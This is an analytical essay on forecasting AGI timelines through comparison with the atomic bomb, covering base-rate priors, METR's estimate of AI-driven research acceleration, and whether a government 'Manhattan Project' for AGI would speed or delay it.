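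So we should give little weight to an expert's claim that AGI is decades away if the expert gives no reasons for it. This does not mean AGI is near, because experts would probably say the same thing if it really were decades away.

### How big a jump was the bomb?

The bomb is also a favorite example of sudden progress. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, measured how sudden it was in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. The study compares explosives by the mass of TNT needed to match a kilogram of each. It fits an exponential trend from gunpowder to the best chemical explosive of the early 1940s. On that trend, explosives would have taken about 7,000 years to reach the Nagasaki bomb. With a straight-line trend, or without the early gunpowder figure, it would still have taken more than 3,000 years.

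The 7,000-year figure is large partly because chemical explosives had hardly improved. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. If that jump, a factor of at least 2,250, equals 7,000 years of earlier progress, then explosives had been improving by about 0.1% a year. In a field where performance doubled every year, the same jump would equal only 11 years of progress. AI has improved far faster than explosives did before 1940, so even an enormous leap in AI would equal far fewer years of earlier progress.

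The bomb looks much less remarkable per dollar. The table gives AI Impacts' rough estimates in 2014 dollars, except for the last row, which uses a cost announced in 2013.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average of the first nine atomic bombs, 1946 | $111,000 |
| 3,000 modern American nuclear weapons, as planned in 2013 | $400 |

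AI Impacts concludes that it is unclear whether the first bombs delivered more explosive power per dollar than earlier explosives, and calls the evidence weak. The figure for the cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission whether he knew what his bomb had cost, and the pilot guessed $25 million.

The comparison also makes the bomb look worse than it was, because the prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the casing and the aircraft. Kistiakowsky's wartime estimate of $50,000 per bomber flight works out at $12,500 for each ton of ordinary explosive delivered. A $25 million bomb with the power of 20,000 tons of TNT comes to $1,250 a ton, a tenth as much. Some of that advantage disappears because one huge explosion wastes energy near its center that many small ones would spread around. Later bombs were probably still good value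 as weapons, but the first few were not if their cost includes the factories.

AI Impacts looked at cost because some theories of gradual progress predict steady gains per dollar much more strongly than steady gains per kilogram. The bomb does not refute those theories. Under them, an AI system could suddenly do something no earlier system could, but be too expensive for wide use at first. Whether such a system counts as AGI could depend on its price, since some definitions require AGI to cost no more than a human worker.

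### Did the chain reaction cause the jump?

Critical mass might seem to explain the jump, since a lump of uranium-235 does almost nothing until it is large enough and then explodes. Yudkowsky has used critical mass as an analogy for AI. An AI that improves itself, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, might make little progress until each improvement led to more than one further improvement of the same size, and then progress very quickly.

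Grace argues that the analogy is about what happens inside a single pile of uranium and has almost nothing to do with the history of explosives. Chemical explosives use chain reactions too. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, so a critical-mass threshold cannot explain why there were no weak nuclear weapons before then. Even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually from 1938 to 1945, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

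The jump in explosive power came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much energy as 18 million kilograms of TNT, and engineers had no energy source in between to use. The Nagasaki bomb released only a small fraction of that energy per kilogram, because most of its weight was not plutonium and most of the plutonium did not split. But a bomb that released a thousandth of its energy per kilogram would still have been more than twice as powerful as any chemical explosive of the same weight.

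To expect a similar jump in AI, we would need to identify an untapped source of performance on a completely different scale from existing methods. Grace saw no obvious candidate in 2015. Her argument shows that the 7,000-year figure is not evidence for rapid self-improvement, which could still happen without such a gap in scale.

The pile analogy has to be judged on its own merits, and it is least helpful on timing. Fermi calculated in advance that his reactor would reach the threshold, *k* = 1, between its 56th and 57th layers. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another page on the book's website, he stopped at 1.0006, and his team already knew that a reaction about 0.65 percent above the threshold would run away. AI researchers have no comparable calculation of how much of their own work must be automated before progress runs away, or of how fast it would then be.

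### The bomb as one case in a base rate

A forecaster who distrusts both experts and analogies can instead ask how long similar projects usually take. A set of similar past cases is called a reference class, and the average speed or frequency of success within it is called a base rate. The best-known forecast of this kind for AGI is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

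He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and since then has learned only how much effort researchers were making and that they had not yet succeeded. In the simplest version each year is one attempt with the same unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains. Every year of failure makes the forecaster somewhat more pessimistic. With Davidson's preferred rule for how fast to update, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

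*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Here *n* is the number of years that have passed without success, and 1/*N* is the chance of success the forecaster would have given the first year. A traditional rule for someone who knows nothing sets *N* at 2. With 64 years of failure by 2020, that gives a 16/81, or 20 percent, chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this rule because it implies a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research. He prefers an *N* of about 300, which gives 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

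The choice of *N* matters more than anything else, and this is where historical cases come in. Davidson uses four reference classes:

- ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build
- important technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020
- inventions that transformed work and society
- notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year

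He considers the first class the most relevant, but warns that all the evidence is fairly weak. He lists 11 successes in that class, with a median time of 75 years, and admits that a list of successes is biased. The bomb took six years and seven months, less than a tenth of that median, so a forecast based on the bomb alone would rely on an unusually fast case.

Davidson also counts attempts by researchers' working years and by computing power, which raises the estimate because both were growing quickly. Overall, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8 percent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent.

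The starting date makes little difference to a forecaster who already expected a long wait, because a few more decades of failure are roughly what they expected. With *N* at 300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. The date matters more for an optimist with *N* at 50, for whom the same change raises the chance from 12 to 19 percent.

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that it is useless to give a probability to the "first trial" at building AGI because that trial is not a clear-cut event. The complaint about the wording is fair, but Davidson can avoid most of the problem by estimating the chance of success over the first 50 or 100 years and working backward to a first-trial probability.

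A more serious limitation is that the method ignores how capable AI has become. With 70 failed years by the end of 2026 and *N* at 300, the simple formula gives a 10/379, or 2.6 percent, chance of AGI by 2036. That estimate has fallen since 2020 only because fewer years remain, even though AI has improved enormously. Davidson says that he leaves out evidence about how close AGI is, and that some people consider this the most important evidence, so his result is a starting point for someone who has not looked at AI yet.

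### An illustration with three start dates

A simpler calculation, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how little the bomb's start date matters. It estimates successes per year by dividing one success, the bomb, by the years the bomb took plus the 70 years of AI research since 1956, which has not yet succeeded.

| Start of the bomb's clock | Years to Trinity | Yearly rate from the bomb alone | Yearly rate with AI's 70 years added |
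|---|---|---|---|
| 1933, Szilard's idea | 12 | 1/12 ≈ 8% | 1/82 ≈ 1.2% |
| 1938, discovery of fission | 6.6 | 1/6.6 ≈ 15% | 1/76.6 ≈ 1.3% |
| 1942, Army takes charge | 3 | 1/3 ≈ 33% | 1/73 ≈ 1.4% |

The choice of starting date changes the rate by a factor of four if we use the bomb alone, but all three dates give nearly the same rate once we include AI's own record. If the bomb's timeline starts in 1938, the bomb alone would imply about an 80 percent chance of AGI within ten years, while the combined rate would imply about 12 percent.

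Adding or removing cases has a much larger effect. Adding one goal that scientists had pursued for 70 years without success would cut the combined rate to about 0.7 percent, while adding one success that took seven years would raise it to 2.4 percent. People usually bring up the bomb because it succeeded quickly, so a reference class built from memorable examples will give too high a rate.

The choice of start date for AI is harder to dismiss. Davidson suggests starting the count in 2000, because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. That would raise the combined rate from 1.3 to 3.1 percent. If the bomb's timeline starts with the discovery of fission, AGI's should arguably start with an equivalent discovery, but nobody knows whether AI has had one. It might be a method researchers already use or something they have not found.

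### Did physicists know more about the bomb than AI researchers know about AGI?

By the spring of 1940, Frisch and Peierls could say what would be enough for a bomb, though they had the amount of material wrong. Ord can chart the bomb's prerequisites, from fission and the chain reaction through isotope separation to a finished weapon. Physicists could have drawn much of that chart in 1941, before the large spending began.

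Nobody can draw such a chart for AGI with any confidence. Yudkowsky expects that after each breakthrough, researchers still will not know how many more they need. The bomb's last few years are therefore a poor guide to AGI's timing unless researchers already have all the important ideas. If they do, the remaining work may be mostly engineering and adding computing power, which money can speed up. If they do not, they may be closer to where Szilard was in 1934, when he had a good idea but did not know how long it would take to find the discovery that would make it work.

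A test could also settle whether the bomb worked, as Trinity did in New Mexico. But AGI has no agreed definition. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or write text. If so, it is risky to treat AI as a single trend. A forecaster can still choose a specific definition, as Davidson does, but people who choose different ones may date AGI's arrival years apart even if they agree about what every system can do.

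In other ways AI is easier to forecast than the bomb was. The American project had to spend nearly $2 billion before it had a weapon it could use, whereas AI companies can sell each model on the way to AGI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. This revenue pays for more computing power, so AI does not depend on a single government decision like Roosevelt's, which was one of the largest uncertainties a forecaster faced in 1940.

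Forecasters can also track AI's progress by comparing each new model with earlier ones on the same tests. Nobody could have done this for the atomic bomb in 1941, because there was no yield to measure until the first bomb exploded in July 1945. However, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

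The bomb's effects also came unusually soon after its arrival. The United States used it in war three weeks after the first test. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Those technologies transformed society only as people and organizations learned to use them. This comparison fits the spread of AI better than the bomb does, but it is less informative about when researchers will first build AGI.

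### Evidence from late 2026

The strongest recent evidence that AGI will arrive soon comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where METR's staff spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. On the simplest reading, the pace without that help would be only about 1.2 times the old rate.

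The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure: either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

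The finding supports Yudkowsky's point about people outside the leading project. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one prominent forecaster had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The change became clear only when METR included unreleased models as well as public ones.

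Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That goes beyond what METR measured. A single doubling of the pace would bring AGI sooner, but progress would run away only if each gain in AI kept increasing the pace further, as in a pile with *k* above 1. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so a runaway is possible, but nobody has shown that AI research has crossed that threshold.

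In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give reasons to expect a longer wait. They agree that AI is improving rapidly on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, but see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They also expect people and organizations to change more slowly than AI does, which would delay AI's effects even if AGI came soon.

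These findings are compatible because METR mostly studied tasks with clear answers. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, like making a program run faster or raising a test score, so AI can speed up the field without being able to run it. When AGI arrives depends on how much of the remaining work requires the open-ended judgment that the agents lacked. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiments regularly with newer models. If reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, that would be much stronger evidence that AGI is near than anything in the history of the bomb.

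## Would a Manhattan Project for AGI make it arrive sooner?

A national project could probably bring AGI forward by about a year if it combined the computing power of rival American companies, and by much less if it only added money. Reorganization and secrecy could easily delay it by as much. The wartime crash program saved more time, perhaps four to ten years, because nobody else was going to pay for an atomic bomb, whereas companies are already paying for AI, and on a larger scale.

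### What people have proposed

The best-known proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which the Commission's twelve members approved unanimously. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission, which advises Congress, wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders. The recommendation has no budget or deadline. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch.

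Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted such a project in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the US government to be running one in some form by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the leading companies merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing more than outright nationalization. He says his main claim describes what will happen, though he also argues that no startup can handle superintelligence (AI much smarter than people).

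Aschenbrenner bases this partly on the history of the bomb, in which officials did little until enough scientists believed a bomb was near. That is roughly right, but Bush changed course in 1941 because the British gave him a plan with a cost and a date, and nobody has a comparable plan for AGI.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the prediction and compares AI to electricity, aerospace and the internet. A commenter replies that those industries had no single difficult step that a government could monitor, whereas the bomb had enrichment and AI may have giant computing clusters. As of early December 2026, the government had not started an AGI project, but Aschenbrenner's deadline was still a year or two away.

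### Is the Genesis Mission an AGI project?

The closest thing to a federal "Manhattan Project" for AI is the Genesis Mission, which is about using AI in science, not building AGI. President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), signed on 24 November 2025, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy also repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project that year, as Berg and Ho (2025) note in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

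The order puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared platform of supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models for particular sciences. Researchers are to use it on problems in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The order doesn't mention AGI, and the work it calls for depends on funding from Congress.

The government's current vocabulary makes the mission sound closer to an AGI project than it is. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* defines the term as a broad technology area that includes machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would cover a spam filter. Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's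 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

By its first anniversary the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Partner organizations had promised $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, and the department had started up a new supercomputer, Lux. In October the department gave $159 million to twelve projects, an average of about $13 million each. They include a simulation of a fusion machine, a database of RNA structures and calculations in particle physics, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

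Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion by July (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Even if they spent it all in one year, it would be less than 0.02 percent of national output, compared with 0.42 percent for the Manhattan Project in 1944. The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, who leads it, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

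### How much could government money add?

Fortune reported in October 2026 that four American companies planned about $740 billion of capital spending that year (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*). The table's shares for 2026 are based on an assumed US output of about $32 trillion.

| Spender | Amount in one year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.94 billion | 0.42% |
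| Amazon, 2026 | About $220 billion | 0.69% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Up to $205 billion | 0.64% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | About $170 billion | 0.53% |
| Meta, 2026 | Up to $145 billion | 0.45% |
| All four companies, 2026 | About $740 billion | 2.3% |

Each company alone plans to spend a larger share than the Manhattan Project did at its peak. The comparison is somewhat unfair because some of the money pays for things like Amazon's warehouses, and some is spent in other countries. But only 18 percent of the total would have to go to AI in the United States to match the wartime peak.

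A government that spent the same share of national output on AGI as the Manhattan Project received in 1944 would add about $134 billion a year, slightly less than Meta plans to spend. Berg and Ho use a trend in which the computing power for the largest AI training runs quadruples every year. At that rate, an 18 percent increase in computing power equals about six weeks of growth.

Berg and Ho, who wrote for the research group Epoch AI, estimated in July 2025 how large a training run a national project could manage by the end of 2027. A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model, and researchers measure its size in arithmetic operations. The first of their two methods starts from a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8 percent of output, the share that all of NASA received at the height of the Apollo program:

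0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

The first 0.8 is the fraction of the budget that buys hardware. The terms in brackets cover three years in which chip performance per dollar rises 30 percent a year. A dollar's worth of chips performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and a 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds. Chips achieve about 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and using less precise numbers doubles their speed.

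Their second method adds up the AI chips the United States would have anyway if sales kept growing, and assumes the project takes over most of them. That gives 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹, which is about 10,000 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and around two years ahead of the trend.

Three years of that budget comes to $732 billion, about what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. So the gain in this estimate would now come mainly from using most of the country's AI chips for one run, rather than from new money. That would leave few chips for experiments or paying customers.

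### What else did the wartime project have?

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) lists five advantages that the bomb project had and AI lacked: settled science, a narrow technical problem, a concentration of the world's experts, enormous funding and the threat of Nazism. Martin and Halina wrote that no AI project came close to the Manhattan Project's funding. Private companies have since changed that, but a government might still provide some of the other advantages.

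| Ingredient | Does AI have it in late 2026? | Likely effect of a national project |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated computing power | No, rival companies divide it | About a year sooner |
| Priority for electricity and permits | Only in part | Months sooner, if these are holding companies back |
| Pooled talent | No | Small, in either direction |
| Secrecy | Only in part | Later |
| A defined end product | No | Little, unless the project chose a narrower goal |

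**Concentrated computing power.** Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI computing under one organization would make the largest project four to five times bigger, which equals about a year of growth on the existing trend. The 2026 spending plans imply a similar gain, since the four companies' total is 3.4 times Amazon's budget, which equals ten or eleven months of growth at a rate of four times a year.

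This would be a one-time gain, since a project can combine the same companies only once. The project would also take chips away from customers whose payments help fund the next generation of data centers. Berg and Ho warn that researchers have to test their methods at intermediate sizes before starting a bigger training run, and think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. The gain in computing power might therefore bring AGI forward by less than its size would suggest.

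A government project could get priority for electricity and permits. The chips in Berg and Ho's second method would need 7.4 gigawatts, while New York City uses 5.7 on average. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build. But companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have important orders filled first. Groves had similar authority during the war.

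This is what companies are least able to supply for themselves. But the government could give them priority and faster permits without creating a national project, so the companies' need for it is a weak argument for merging them.

**Pooled talent.** During the war, many of the world's best physicists worked for one employer. AI researchers work for competing companies, and Martin and Halina doubt that a modern state could persuade them to move to a remote government laboratory. A merged team could share methods that the companies now hide from each other and stop repeating each other's experiments. But competition keeps several approaches going at once, and the Manhattan Project's centrifuge work had no such competition. Some researchers would probably refuse to join or fail the security checks.

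**Secrecy.** Wartime secrecy mainly protected a lead, and Szilard thought it delayed the bomb by eighteen months. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, but they are far less secure than a weapons laboratory. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs.

In a chapter on security, Aschenbrenner argues that only the government can protect AI secrets from a determined foreign state. He proposes that researchers work in secure rooms, under constant monitoring and with limits on their freedom to leave. He accepts that this would slow them down, but thinks a country is better off working at 90 percent of normal speed than working at full speed and losing all its secrets.

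Suppose that pooled computing power saved a year of work and security slowed everything by 10 percent. If AGI were otherwise ten years away, the remaining nine years of work would take ten, and the project would save no time. If security slowed the work by a third, the project would save no time even if AGI were only three years away. Accepting such a slowdown is reasonable for somebody whose main concern is staying ahead of China, but not for somebody who wants AGI as soon as possible.

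The Manhattan Project had a defined end product, but AGI has no agreed test like Trinity. Even the Commission's definition is unclear. The Commission describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, and in the same sentence expects them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. AI could reach the first of these goals years before the second. A project would probably need a narrower target, such as AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher.

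But a vague goal does less harm in AI than it would have in 1942. Groves needed to know what his factories should make, while a large computing cluster is useful whichever training method turns out to work.

### Is the science ready?

In *Laughable Madness*, his 2024 response to the Commission, Thórisson argues that money cannot force AGI into existence because nobody has a proper theory of intelligence. The Manhattan Project had a solid foundation in physics and chemistry. He thinks an AGI project would be more like a giant program to make gold in the 1100s, when alchemists had impressive tools but no idea what matter was made of. He predicts a "linear and disappointing continuation" of existing AI, and notes that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe.

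That prediction now looks wrong. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Researchers achieved this without the theory that Thórisson considers essential. It is not unusual for engineering to come before theory. People used steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics.

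The contrast with the bomb is also less sharp than Thórisson, Martin and Halina suggest, because Groves ordered his factories before physicists had finished the science. Still, those physicists knew what would be enough for a bomb, and nobody yet knows what would be enough for AGI. AI has improved without a theory, but the lack of one makes a crash program harder to plan, because a larger computing cluster might not help much if AGI requires a new idea.

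### Would the project stay under control?

In 2013, Wellerstein objected to repeated calls for new Manhattan Projects, which people had by then proposed for cancer, solar power and even nutritional supplements. He argued that people who make these calls forget what the original was like. Secrecy kept most of Congress from questioning the rising cost and hid a change of purpose from deterring Germany to bombing Japan. The government set up a committee to consider postwar problems only in May 1945, two months before Trinity, and still had no coherent policy on atomic energy when the war ended.

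Groves spent extra money to protect his schedule, so the overruns are not a reason to expect a slow project. Wellerstein's other points are about whether anyone would supervise the project properly. Aschenbrenner agrees that Congress should know about an AGI project, and suggests that the Senate confirm its leaders. He adds that the alternative is to leave an equally powerful technology to company executives, who answer to fewer people than a president does.

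That is a fair reply on secrecy, but it doesn't address the lack of time. If a project brought AGI forward by a year, the government would have a year less to decide how to use it. Martin and Halina see this as the one way AI does resemble the bomb. Chicago scientists warned in the Franck Report of June 1945 that using the bomb in war could set off an arms race, but they could not change the decision. The people who build AGI may have just as little say, whether they work for a company or the state.

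Wellerstein would accept another Manhattan Project only in response to a danger like the one people feared from a Nazi bomb. Supporters of an AGI project believe a Chinese lead would be such a danger. The wartime case is a reason to check that belief carefully, because American leaders feared a German bomb long after Germany had decided not to build one.

### Would a project provoke rivals?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American AGI project would be dangerous because rivals would not wait for it to succeed. If China believed that superintelligence would give the United States lasting dominance, it would have a strong reason to sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. Corentin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the main reason for racing, that superintelligence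 would be militarily decisive, also makes a race likely to cause a war. They add that racing raises the risk of losing control of the AI.

Aschenbrenner answers that China will start its own large effort or steal American work, whatever the United States does. He proposes that democracies form an alliance, similar to the wartime agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill, and offer to share the peaceful benefits with countries that give up their own superintelligence projects.

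An official race would make things worse even if he is right that China would compete anyway. The Manhattan Project did not provoke Germany or Japan because neither government knew how serious it was. Wellerstein notes that nobody could publicly call for an atomic bomb project, since the idea was secret. Congress would have to debate an AGI project openly, and satellites could detect a cluster that used more power than New York City.

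A Manhattan Project for AGI could speed up AGI or delay it. Sabotage might delay the American project by months or years. But if China responded with a crash program of its own, AGI might arrive sooner, even if the American project failed.

### Pacing instead of racing

By late 2026 some of the people best placed to lead such a project wanted to slow down. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, Giella reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

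David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by making it harder for new competitors to enter. The concern is reasonable, since a company as large as Anthropic can afford tests and evaluators more easily than a newcomer. But a rule that benefits a company can also be good for everyone else, so the charge does not show that the rules are unnecessary.

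Government involvement could therefore make AGI arrive later. Even Aschenbrenner thinks the people running a national project might want to give up part of their lead to work on safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months. If reaching AGI took four more models, each much stronger than the last, and companies had to wait before building each one, the waits under Amodei's plan would add eight to twelve months. That is about as much time as a national project might save by pooling the country's computing power.
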